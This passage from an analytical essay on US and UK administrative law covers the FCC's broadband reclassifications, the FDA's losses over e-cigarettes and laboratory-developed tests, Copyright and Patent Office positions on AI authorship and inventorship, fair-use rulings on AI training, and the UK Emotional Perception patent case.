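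Comparing investment before and after a rule change is a weak test of the rule's effect, because investment can fall when a company has just finished upgrading its network or rise when a competitor has started. The reversals weakened the test further. Networks take years to plan and build, and a company deciding what to spend in 2016 had good reason to doubt that the rules would last, so even a well-measured effect from those years would be poor evidence of what permanent rules would do. The FCC also reported in 2015 that more than 1,000 rural phone companies had chosen to keep offering broadband as common carriers. They may have had special reasons, but their choice is hard to reconcile with the idea that Title II makes investment unattractive for everyone.

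The evidence on consumer harm has a similar problem. The FCC had found several times that broadband providers had both the means and the motive to harm websites and customers. In the repeal, it said that almost no such incidents had occurred since 2010, when it began making providers disclose how they manage their networks, and it gave disclosure much of the credit. The D.C. Circuit was "troubled" that the FCC had not dealt with the fact that providers had been under some form of open-Internet restriction for much of the previous two decades. Their good behaviour during those years might show either that the rules were unnecessary or that they worked.

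The two sides also disagreed about competition. Opponents of the repeal pointed out that almost half of Americans had at most one provider of fast wired broadband at home, and that another 45% had two. The FCC cited research suggesting that two providers are enough for meaningful competition. It also expected antitrust and consumer protection law to deal with any abuses. The court called this argument "anemic" and said it "barely survives" review.

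Privacy was at stake as well as net neutrality. *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, says the 2024 order would probably have stopped providers from selling customers' location data without consent. That benefit might have been easier to demonstrate than any effect on investment.

### What the end of deference fixes

While *Chevron* lasted, the FCC could change broadband's legal category whenever its leadership changed, if it gave reasons. This let elections affect policy and let the agency correct mistakes or respond to new technology without waiting for Congress. But nobody could rely on a classification lasting. The common-carrier classification was in force for only about three years, and its supporters and opponents fought over it in court for far longer.

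The Sixth Circuit said that *Loper Bright* would let it "end the FCC's vacillations", and it largely has. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* also describes the end of deference as a limit on agency reversals. Broadband companies can now plan without expecting a new federal regime after each election. States also benefit, because the ruling leaves their net neutrality laws in effect, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reports. The FCC is unlikely to be able to preempt those laws, because the ruling leaves it with little authority over broadband. Companies that operate nationally may therefore have to follow rules that differ by state instead of federal rules that change over time.

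If the court misread the statute, however, the FCC can no longer correct the error. A definition that Congress wrote when most people used dial-up now governs broadband until Congress or a higher court intervenes. The judges acknowledged the FCC's "significant expertise" in a complicated field but said that this expertise could not override the statute's plain meaning.

A future FCC could still try to reclassify broadband with a new order, because the Sixth Circuit's reading binds only the courts in its four states. The agency would have to hope that the lottery assigning legal challenges to a circuit sends the case to friendlier judges. It would then have to persuade them without deference, despite another circuit's precedent and probably the major questions doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) warns that other agencies are in a similar position. Orders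 that courts upheld under *Chevron* may be safe, but a new order that uses the same legal theory may not be.

The remaining option is for Congress to legislate. Several bills from 2019 and 2020 would have written basic net neutrality rules into the statute and let the FCC enforce them without treating broadband companies as common carriers. A 2022 bill would have defined broadband as a telecommunications service, but neither it nor the earlier bills became law.

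## E-cigarettes, laboratory tests and the FDA

The FDA acted early against e-cigarettes and held back for decades on laboratory tests, and it lost in court both times. Both disputes arose under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Soon after the e-cigarette dispute began, Congress passed another law that the agency could use instead, but the agency had no comparable law for laboratory tests.

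### Three definitions and two awkward products

The 1938 Act defines a drug as an article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect "the structure or any function of the body". A device has similar purposes but does not work mainly through chemical action. The statute's list of devices includes instruments, machines, implants, reagents used in laboratory tests, and any "similar or related article". A product that joins a drug to a device is a combination product. New drugs and the riskiest new devices need FDA approval before sale.

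In June 2009 Congress added a third category, the tobacco product. The Tobacco Act defines it as "any product made or derived from tobacco that is intended for human consumption", but excludes drugs, devices and combinations of the two.

An e-cigarette heats a liquid containing nicotine into a vapour that the user inhales. Nicotine affects the body, so e-cigarettes seem to meet the definition of a drug. But a drug must be safe and effective for its intended use, and it is hard to say what "effective" means for something people buy for pleasure. The tobacco category is also an awkward fit, because the cartridge contains no tobacco, only nicotine extracted from the plant.

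A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The Congressional Research Service gives genomic testing for cancer and most newborn screening as examples. If a company sells a test as a kit, the kit is a device. A laboratory that runs its own test uses similar chemicals and machines but sells only a result, so the question was whether it was making a "device" at all.

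### The detained shipments

NJOY, a company that had imported e-cigarettes since 2007, sold them for "smoking pleasure" and made no medical claims. In April 2009 the FDA refused entry to one of its shipments on the ground that the products appeared to be unapproved drug-device combinations. Another importer, Smoking Everywhere, sued that month, and NJOY joined the case. A trial judge in Washington ordered the FDA to stop in January 2010, and the appeals court upheld the order that December in the D.C. Circuit's *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010). (Sottera was NJOY's legal name.)

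The FDA's difficulty was that it had already lost a case over ordinary cigarettes. In 1996 it had claimed authority over them as devices for delivering nicotine, but the Supreme Court rejected that claim in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). Since the FDA considered tobacco unsafe, treating cigarettes as drugs or devices would have forced it to ban them, yet Congress had passed six laws that assumed they would stay on sale. The FDA had also told Congress for decades that it had no power over tobacco sold without health claims.

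In *Sottera* the FDA argued that this precedent covered only the products in those six laws, such as cigarettes and chewing tobacco. Judge Stephen Williams, who later dissented in the broadband cases, read it as covering every tobacco product sold without a therapeutic claim. Judge Merrick Garland thought that reading went too far, and observed that it would make a syringe full of nicotine a tobacco product. He still voted against the FDA, because the 2009 Act expressly covers products "derived from" tobacco.

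The FDA had a precedent from 1987, when it warned the maker of the Favor Smokeless Cigarette, a small tube of nicotine solution, that the product was an unapproved drug. Garland considered Favor indistinguishable from an e-cigarette. But the warning did not help the FDA in 2010, because nobody had challenged it in court and the agency had told the justices in its *Brown & Williamson* brief that it had treated tobacco products as drugs only when sellers made therapeutic claims.

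The Tobacco Act also weakened the FDA's case for keeping e-cigarettes out of the country while the lawsuit continued. NJOY was losing its American business, and the trial judge noted that the FDA had cited no evidence of harm to anyone. The D.C. Circuit added that the FDA could reduce any harm under its "unquestioned" authority over tobacco products.

When the FDA stopped the shipment in April 2009, it didn't yet have authority under the Tobacco Act, which Congress passed two months later. Using the drug rules was a reasonable gamble then, because the alternative was to wait. The FDA's decision to keep fighting for them after June is harder to defend, because by then it could have acted on a sound reading of the law instead of a doubtful one.

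### A rule in 2016 and a deadline in 2020

The Tobacco Act applied immediately to cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco. To regulate other products under the Act, the FDA had to issue a "deeming rule" extending it to them. The agency announced in April 2011 that it would do this for e-cigarettes, but it didn't publish the proposed rule until April 2014 or the final rule until May 2016, almost five and a half years after it lost *Sottera*.

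The rule took effect on 8 August 2016. From then on, sellers could not supply e-cigarettes to anyone under 18, and a new product needed FDA authorisation before it went on sale. Products already on the market could stay there while their makers prepared applications, which were due by 8 August 2018.

In 2017 the FDA issued guidance moving that deadline to August 2022. Paediatricians and health groups sued, and in May 2019 a federal trial judge in Maryland set the extension aside. He found that the FDA had in effect suspended a requirement Congress had imposed, and had done so without notice and comment. He later set a deadline of May 2020, which was pushed back to 9 September 2020 because of the pandemic. By then more than eleven years had passed since the FDA turned away NJOY's shipment.

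The category held up much better in court than the first one. In December 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2016 rule against an e-cigarette company's challenge. But the definition covered only products "derived from tobacco", and some companies switched to nicotine made in a laboratory. In March 2022 Congress extended the definition to nicotine from any source.

### What the delay did to young people

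In the government's National Youth Tobacco Survey, students report whether they have used e-cigarettes in the past 30 days. The figures for 2011 and 2015 come from AHA's *CDC* (2016), a hospital association's summary of the official report. *Tobacco Use Among Middle and High School Students*, the next edition of that report, gives the 2016 figures. The high school figure for 2019, the peak year, is in the CDC's *Tobacco Product Use Among High School Students*. The most recent figures come from *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026).

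| Year | High school | Middle school | Federal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | 0.6% | FDA announces that it will write a rule |
| 2015 | 16.0% | 5.3% | Rule proposed but not final |
| 2016 | 11.3% | 4.3% | Rule takes effect in August |
| 2019 | 27.5% | 10.5% | Rule in force, applications not yet due |
| 2025 | 7.1% | 2.6% | Products need FDA authorisation |

In the first two rows, use among high school students rose more than tenfold while the FDA had no rule. The delay probably caused some of that rise, because until August 2016 there was no national minimum age, and anyone could launch a new flavour or a stronger device without asking the FDA.

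Juul, the brand most closely associated with the later surge, is the best argument against the delay. It went on sale in June 2015, early enough to stay on the market under the 2016 rule while its maker prepared an application. If the FDA had finished its rule in 2012 or 2013, Juul would have needed authorisation before launching. The agency might have granted it, but it could have reviewed the nicotine content and marketing first.

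Other parts of the record don't fit a simple story about delay. Student use fell by more than a quarter between the 2015 and 2016 surveys, before the rule took effect, and then more than doubled by 2019, when the rule was in force. By that time the problem was the FDA's decision to postpone the application deadline, which was unrelated to any doubt about the legal category. Most states had also banned sales to minors well before 2016, so a federal age limit would have changed less than one might think.

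The decline since 2019 has several possible causes. Gentzke, Wang and colleagues, in *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*, found that use had already dropped by the 2020 survey, conducted before the September deadline. In the preceding months, an outbreak of vaping-related lung injuries had made national news, Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, and the FDA had begun acting against flavoured cartridges. These effects cannot be separated using the survey data. The survey also switched from paper to electronic questionnaires in 2019, and in 2025 the average response rate among schools was only 36%.

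Legal authority also did not give the FDA control of the market. Seaman Jones and colleagues report that 64% of young e-cigarette users in 2025 had used Geek Bar, a disposable brand that the FDA had not authorised. The young people who still vape seem to do it more often. Glantz (2026) calculates in *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA's permissive policy* that daily use among current users rose from 9.4% in 2014 to 35.4% in 2025. Seaman Jones and colleagues, using the same survey, put the 2025 figure at 27.5%.

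### Adults who want to quit

If the FDA had won *Sottera*, e-cigarettes could have stayed off the American market until a company proved one safe and effective as a drug. That would have protected teenagers but done some harm to adult smokers.

There is good evidence that keeping e-cigarettes off the market would have made it harder for some smokers to quit. In a British trial published in 2019, Peter Hajek and colleagues randomly assigned 886 people at stop-smoking clinics to e-cigarettes or to nicotine replacement such as patches and gum. After a year, 18.0% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the nicotine replacement group. Cochrane reviews, which pool medical trials, have also found that e-cigarettes help more people quit than nicotine replacement does. However, everyone in the British trial had asked for help and received counselling, so smokers who buy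 a device in a shop may do less well. Of those who had quit with an e-cigarette, 80% were still using one at the end of the year.

This evidence supports making e-cigarettes available to adults, but not every kind. In 2026 the FDA authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time, for adult smokers. ABC News' *How parents can talk to their kids about vaping* (2026) reports that, according to an FDA memo, these are not significantly better than tobacco-flavoured ones at helping people quit. Nearly nine in ten young users choose flavoured products.

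Although the FDA lost in 2010, the court sent it to the Tobacco Act, which suits this conflict better than drug law does. The Tobacco Act requires the FDA, when it reviews a new tobacco product, to consider the whole population, including smokers who might quit and non-smokers who might start. The drug rules focus on the people a drug is meant to treat.

### Thirty years of holding back

The FDA's authority over modern devices dates from 1976, when most laboratory-developed tests were fairly simple and hospitals ran them for their own patients. The agency did not try to regulate these tests. Congress regulated laboratories separately through the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, administers CLIA. It inspects laboratories and sets standards for their staff and methods, but it doesn't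 require them to prove, before selling a test, that its results provide useful information about a patient's health.

In the 1990s the FDA began to say that these tests were devices. In a 1997 notice it described laboratories that develop tests as manufacturers, but said it would generally not enforce the device rules against them, a policy it called enforcement discretion. Over the following decades, large commercial laboratories began testing samples from across the country, often with complex genetic methods, and makers of test kits complained that competitors could sell equivalent results without FDA review.

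The FDA tried to end the exemption with draft guidance in 2014 but gave up in 2016. Bills to create a separate category for diagnostic tests failed in Congress. In early 2020 the FDA required laboratories to get emergency authorisation for their COVID-19 tests, then relaxed the requirement at the end of February after widespread complaints that it was slowing testing. Laboratories took this as a warning of what regular oversight would be like.

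The FDA finally proposed a rule in October 2023 and issued it on 6 May 2024. The operative change added ten words to a regulation defining test products as devices: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The agency planned to phase in the requirements over four years, starting in May 2025.

The FDA estimated that its proposed rule would bring benefits of $31.41 billion a year and cost $5.87 billion a year. Its *Laboratory Developed Tests Regulatory Impact Analysis (Final Rule)* (2024) gave far lower estimates of $3.51 billion and $1.29 billion. Most of the benefits came from avoiding harm to patients from wrong test results. Both sets of figures are yearly averages over 20 years at a 7% discount rate. The estimates for the final rule range from $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion for benefits and from $566 million to $3.56 billion for costs.

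The FDA's estimate of the rule's benefits had fallen by 89% and its estimate of the costs by 78%. One likely reason is that the final rule let tests already on the market continue without FDA review of their accuracy. The FDA allowed this because doctors and patients had come to depend on those tests. Its long inaction had therefore probably made the rule much less valuable even before any judge became involved.

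### The Texas ruling

Two trade groups, the American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology, sued in Texas. On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of the federal trial court ruled that the FDA had no authority over laboratory-developed tests and vacated the agency's rule. Papagiannopoulos writes in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that the subject has been one of the most contested in food and drug law for decades.

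Jordan began with the word "device". Everything on the statutory list, from instruments to implants, is a physical object, and he read "similar or related article" as limited to objects too. In his view, a laboratory-developed test is a professional service in which trained staff apply a method to a patient's sample, interpret the results and report them to a doctor. The staff may use devices, but that doesn't make the test a device, just as using a scalpel doesn't make surgery a device.

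The FDA's best reply was that a test is a system of reagents, instruments and instructions, which is plainly a device when a company packages it in a box. A false cancer result does the same harm wherever the test was made. This is a strong argument about risk, and Jordan's distinction does leave similar tests under different rules. But the statute regulates articles, and a service does not become an article just because it is risky.

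Jordan concluded that the FDA's position conflicted with longstanding industry practice as well as with the statute. Congress had created a separate system for laboratories in 1988, before the FDA publicly claimed that their tests were devices, and laboratories had operated under it ever since. Because *Loper Bright* had ended deference to agencies nine months earlier, Jordan decided the meaning of "device" for himself.

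The FDA did not appeal, MedTech Dive reported, so no appellate court has ruled on the question. In September 2025 the agency deleted the ten words. It skipped public comment, citing good cause, because the court had left it nothing to decide.

The FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) updated the estimates to 2024 prices. Without the rule, the public would forgo about $3.72 billion a year in benefits and save about $1.44 billion in costs, a net loss of roughly $2.3 billion. It is odd that the FDA published this figure after declining to appeal the decision vacating the rule. The FDA cautioned that the ranges for benefits and costs overlap, so the rule's costs might have exceeded its benefits, and that it had not counted any effect on innovation.

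It estimated that only $0.34 million had been wasted on the rule, the cost of reading and understanding it. That is surely too low for the whole industry, because some laboratories must have hired staff or begun building complaint systems for the first deadline. But the ruling came five weeks before that deadline, and most of the expensive requirements were years away. The FDA's slow phase-in kept the cost of undoing the rule small, but it also meant that the rule never produced any benefits.

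Attention has since moved to CLIA, the laboratory law. In 2026 the Medicare agency asked for views on its CLIA regulations. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) replied that all testing laboratories should meet or exceed CLIA standards, but warned against limits on innovation.

The distinction between an object and a service also increasingly matters for medical AI. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes legal experts' doubts about the FDA's authority over generative AI that can perform a doctor's duties. A developer could use Jordan's reasoning to argue that such a system provides a professional service. The FDA would have a better answer than it had in Texas, because in 2016 Congress excluded certain kinds of software from the definition of a device. That exclusion would make little sense if no software could be a device.

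### Comparing the two defeats

The e-cigarette case took less than 20 months from the refused shipment to the appellate ruling. NJOY lost sales, but few companies were involved and, by NJOY's account, nobody made e-cigarettes in the United States. The ruling settled which law the FDA had to use, and most of the harm that followed came from the agency's delay in using it.

The FDA avoided a court fight over laboratory tests for about thirty years and gained little from it. It insisted throughout that it had authority over the tests, but it did not enforce that claim, so nobody had a reason to sue and no court ruled on the question while the industry was small. By the time the question reached court, the laboratories could point to decades of investment and a separate regulatory system. The delay also lost the FDA the benefit of *Chevron* deference, which *Loper Bright* ended 53 days after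 the agency issued its rule.

An earlier rule might still have failed. Jordan's argument that a device is a physical object could have been made in 1995, and a judge who thought the statute clear would not have deferred to the FDA even then. Industry reliance can't have been decisive on its own, because the FDA lost *Sottera* when the e-cigarette industry barely existed. In both cases the judges looked first at the statute and used the FDA's past conduct to support their reading of it.

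Even so, an early defeat over laboratory tests would have done less harm. The FDA could have brought a case against a single laboratory in the 1990s, when there were fewer tests to disrupt. If it had lost, Congress would have known that nobody had the power to check these tests before sale. Congress might still have been slow to fix this, since it took nine years to pass the Tobacco Act after *Brown & Williamson*. But nine years after a ruling in the late 1990s would still have been well before the FDA proposed its rule.

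## Copyright and patent offices and AI

The FDA could leave laboratory tests alone for decades because laboratories did not have to apply to it. Copyright and patent offices rarely have that choice, because an official must grant or refuse each application, and a refused applicant can go to court. The American offices set out their views on AI before courts had dealt with the hardest questions. The British patent office followed the courts, changing its practice after each of three judgments in the same case.

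### Who counts as an author

The US Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship" but does not define an author. In 2022 the Copyright Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel, then learned that the applicant had made the pictures with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written prompts. In February 2023 it limited the registration to the text and the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Makes AI Authorship Policy Official* (2023).

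The U.S. Copyright Office turned this approach into general guidance a month later with its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), which took effect on 16 March. Examiners ask whether a person or a machine produced the expression in a work, such as the wording of a poem or the composition of a picture. If a user types a prompt and the system works out the rest, the Office compares the user to a client instructing a commissioned artist and does not consider the user the author. This view depends partly on the Office's judgment that users of the systems then available "do not exercise ultimate creative control" over the results. People can still claim copyright in what they write or draw themselves, creative changes they make to AI output, and a creative arrangement of AI-made pieces.

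Suppose a writer produces a picture book with her own text and Midjourney illustrations. To register it, she has to take several steps.

- She decides whether the AI-made part is more than trivial. In a webinar, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), officials suggested asking whether the material would qualify for copyright if a person had made it.
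- She names herself, and not Midjourney, as the author, and claims the text and any creative arrangement of text and pictures.
- She excludes the illustrations in a separate part of the form and briefly describes them.
- If she has already registered the book without mentioning Midjourney, she files a correction.

The Copyright Alliance's *Three Takeaways When Registering Your Copyright in an AI-Assisted Work* stresses that applicants must disclose AI material. If an applicant conceals the material, the Office can cancel the registration, and a court can disregard it in a later lawsuit.

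If she follows the guidance, she can sue a rival who copies her text, but not one who takes a single illustration. If a court later protects AI users more generously, she can probably widen her registration. But American law generally allows fixed "statutory" damages only for infringements that begin after registration, so she may recover little for earlier copying of the pictures.

### What Thaler settled

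The first appellate ruling came from a case that predated the guidance. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Office refused, a trial judge upheld the refusal in August 2023, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 18 March 2025.

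The court relied on how the Copyright Act as a whole treats authors. They own property, their copyrights last for their lifetime plus 70 years, and their surviving spouses can inherit some of their rights. None of this makes sense for a machine. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) quotes the judges' conclusion that the Act is "best read as making humanity a necessary condition for authorship". The judges also noted that the Office had required a human author since 1973, and inferred that Congress accepted this view when it kept the word "author" in the 1976 Act. That inference helped the Office, and the judges could not have drawn it from a reading first announced in 2023.

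The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026, more than seven years after Thaler's application. The Office's review accounted for part of that time. The lawsuit took 33 months to reach an appellate ruling, close to the median for cases that start in a trial court.

Thaler argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The D.C. Circuit refused to consider this because he had told the Office that no human was involved. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* calls this unresolved question "crucial". The judges also did not decide how much a person must contribute, according to JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection* (2025). Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* expects the ruling to have little practical effect, since applicants can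 name the person who used the AI as the author.

That is less true of the guidance than of the ruling, because the Office can accept a human name on the form and still refuse to protect the picture. The guidance combines two readings of the law, that a machine can't be an author and that prompts alone don't make the user one. *Thaler* confirmed only the first, and the second matters far more to people who use these tools.

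### Allen's 624 prompts

*Allen v. Perlmutter* tests the second reading. Jason Allen won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with Midjourney and then edited. He told the Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts. The Office was willing to consider his own edits if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had generated. He refused, and the Office rejected the application in September 2023. Allen sued in the federal trial court in Colorado a year later.

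Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him, chosen his clothes and arranged the light, even though a machine made the picture. Allen says he too had an image in mind and kept adjusting his instructions until the machine produced it. The Office answers that he is claiming expression that Midjourney created. A photographer who moves a lamp can largely predict what will change, whereas the same prompt can produce a different image each time. On this view, entering 624 prompts is like repeatedly asking a commissioned artist to try again.

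Both analogies have weaknesses. Wildlife photographers own their pictures even though they control very little of what happens in front of the lens. But they do choose the viewpoint and the moment, whereas a short prompt may leave almost every visual choice to the system. The number of prompts is weak evidence of control, because a person can write hundreds without controlling the result, or control it closely with ten.

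Each side has asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. The U.S. Copyright Office made its request in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists no ruling since. An appeal would go to the Tenth Circuit, which could disagree with the Office without contradicting *Thaler*.

Even a victory for the Office may not last, because newer tools let users redraw only part of an image. In a January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Office still held that prompts alone gave users too little control, but said that such editing tools might give them enough. Because this view is guidance, the Office can revise it as the tools change. A court ruling based on how Midjourney worked in 2022 might leave less room to adjust.

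### A report on training that binds nobody

Copyright law raises the separate question of whether companies may copy works to train their models. American law permits some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. A use that does something new with the work is "transformative", which helps the defendant.

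The Copyright Office doesn't decide infringement cases, so it can only offer an opinion on fair use. In a "pre-publication" report on generative AI training, released on 9 May 2025, it concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. Research would usually qualify, but companies would have a much weaker case if they used huge numbers of works to produce competing content, especially if they had obtained those works illegally.

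The Office also argued that a model could harm the market for an author's book without ever reproducing it, by generating so many books of the same kind that they reduce the author's sales. The Office called this market dilution and acknowledged that it was "uncharted territory".

Within seven weeks, two judges in the same San Francisco courthouse had ruled on the issue. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors suing it had made the wrong arguments and produced too little evidence. He added that in many circumstances such training would be illegal.

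| Question | Copyright Office | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is training transformative? | It depends on what the model does | Yes, exceedingly | Yes, highly |
| Does market dilution count? | Yes | No | Yes, but the authors did not prove it |
| Do lost fees for training licences count? | Yes, where a market exists or is likely | No | No |
| Do pirated copies matter? | They weigh against fair use but do not decide it | A pirated permanent library is not fair use | They are relevant but did not defeat Meta here |

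Alsup compared the dilution argument to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. The analogy is weak because no school can produce millions of books a day. Chhabria accepted the argument, and thought it would often be decisive if authors had evidence of lost sales. But his agreement is little evidence that the report influenced him, because he had raised the same concern at a hearing on 1 May, eight days before the Office released it. He rejected the Office's position on licence fees because he thought it was circular to count a lost fee before deciding whether the author was entitled to charge one.

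Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The settlement removed the most obvious route to an appellate ruling on Alsup's reasoning.

### The first appellate ruling on training

The first appeals court ruling on AI training came in a case that Thomson Reuters filed against ROSS Intelligence in 2020. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points in court decisions. ROSS wanted to build a rival that answered questions in plain language. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of headnotes to frame the memos' questions.

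In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held on 29 September that copyright protected 2,243 of these headnotes and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. The court called the matter "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS argued that it had used the headnotes only in training and had never shown them to customers. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the judges looked instead at the ultimate purpose of the use. Both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so ROSS's use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could also have written its questions from ten million free judicial opinions, but copying the headnotes was easier.

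This is close to the Office's view that training is only modestly transformative when the product serves the same audience as the original, but the similarity again does not show influence. The trial judge ruled against ROSS in February 2025, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* records, three months before the Office's report came out. The appeals court also did not need the dilution argument, because ROSS was trying to replace Westlaw directly.

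The ruling may not help much in the chatbot cases, because ROSS's tool wrote nothing and only returned passages from existing court opinions. Jahner (2026) also points out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Still, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in those suits almost immediately.

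The ruling came too late to matter to ROSS. The company had closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before it learned whether it had broken the law.

The day after the Copyright Office released its report, the Trump administration dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, who sued to keep her job. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an order letting her stay in office for the time being. The report was still a pre-publication version more than a year after its release, but Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* notes that she could now publish it formally, which would give copyright owners somewhat better support in court.

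Almost nothing would have to be undone if courts disagreed with the report, because it didn't require any company to change anything. It has also brought little certainty. It gives judges a detailed account of the technology and the arguments, but each judge can use the parts that seem persuasive and ignore the rest.

### Two tests for inventors in 21 months

The US Patent and Trademark Office changed its position on AI without a court requiring it to. The starting point was *Thaler v. Vidal*, another of Stephen Thaler's cases, in which the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, held in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being. As with copyright, the ruling left open how much the human must do.

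In February 2024 the Patent Office issued its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. It borrowed the Federal Circuit's test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998) for deciding which members of a human team count as joint inventors. At least one person had to contribute significantly to each claim, meaning each numbered statement of what the patent covers. The contribution had to be significant relative to the whole invention and go beyond explaining what was already well known.

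In one of the Office's examples, two engineers ask an AI system to design a part for a model car. They are not inventors if they merely accept the design or build it as instructed, but they can be if they experiment with it and alter it significantly. Writing a prompt could also qualify them as inventors if they wrote it to draw out a particular solution to a specific problem.

In November 2025, under a new administration, the Office withdrew this guidance entirely. It reasoned that the *Pannu* test determines which of several people are joint inventors, so it does not apply when one person works with AI, because an AI system is not a person. The Office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and applies the traditional test of whether a human conceived the invention. In patent law, conception means forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete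 and working invention.

The test in the 2025 guidance may be harder for applicants to satisfy as worded, even though the guidance removes a special inquiry for AI. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the model supplies the structure. Under the 2024 guidance, the chemist could point to a carefully designed prompt and later improvements as a significant contribution. Under the 2025 guidance, she has to show that she conceived the whole molecule, even though she first saw it in the model's output. She might argue that she completed the idea when she recognised and tested the result, but it is uncertain how a court would respond.

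The patent office presumes that the inventors named on an application are the right ones, so examiners will seldom question whether a human made the invention. This is convenient for applicants at first, but a company accused of infringing the patent can argue years later that no human did. Patents generally last 20 years from filing, so courts may eventually judge patents from 2024 and 2026 by the same standard, regardless of the office's guidance when it granted them.

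The two American offices also differ in how quickly their interpretations of the law reach a court. An applicant refused by the Copyright Office has a reason to sue at once, but when the Patent Office interprets the law generously and grants a patent, nobody may have a reason to object until the patent becomes valuable.

### A neural network in the British courts

The British dispute was about what people can patent. Under the Patents Act 1977, which follows the European Patent Convention, a "program for a computer" is not an invention, but the exclusion applies only to a program "as such". Chambers' *Emotional Perception* sets out both provisions. Software that improves a car's brakes can therefore qualify for a patent, while software that automates bookkeeping usually can't. The difficulty is deciding what separates the two kinds of software.

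From 2006, British examiners used a four-step test from a case called *Aerotel*. They interpreted the claim, identified what the invention contributed, asked whether that contribution fell solely within an excluded category, and checked whether the contribution was technical. The European Patent Office interpreted the same treaty differently, and under its approach a claim that includes any computer hardware escapes the exclusion. The examiner then decides whether the invention is inventive enough, disregarding features that don't help solve a technical problem, and much of the filtering happens at this stage.

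Emotional Perception AI developed a system for recommending music and other media. It trained an artificial neural network on pairs of tracks so that the network would give similar outputs, based on measurable sound, for tracks that people described in similar terms. Mondaq's *Emotional Perception* explains that the company claimed the training method as new, not the network's structure. The UK Intellectual Property Office refused the application in 2022, and the case went through three courts.

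| Date | Decision | What examiners did with neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The High Court holds that the exclusion does not apply | Stopped objecting to them as computer programs |
| July 2024 | The Court of Appeal reverses | Treated them like any other software again |
| February 2026 | The Supreme Court reverses and abandons *Aerotel* | Began using the European approach |

The High Court judge thought that a trained network was not a program in the relevant sense, because it had learned from examples instead of following a programmer's instructions. Within days, the Office told examiners to apply the ruling while it appealed. The Court of Appeal disagreed with the judge, holding that a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instruct a computer just as ordinary code does. It also thought that recommending a song for its emotional qualities was not a technical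 achievement.

The Supreme Court agreed that the network was a program, but held that the claims covered more than a program "as such" because they involved hardware. It unanimously replaced *Aerotel* with the European approach, according to Morgan Lewis' *UK Supreme Court Resets Approach to Patentability of Computer-Implemented Inventions* (2026). The Office issued interim guidance, which Harkness discusses in *Interim guidance from the UK IPO on computer-implemented inventions* (2026), and then a full practice notice on 14 July. UKIPO's *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026) calls the judgment's effect on the law "immediate".

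### What the reversals cost applicants

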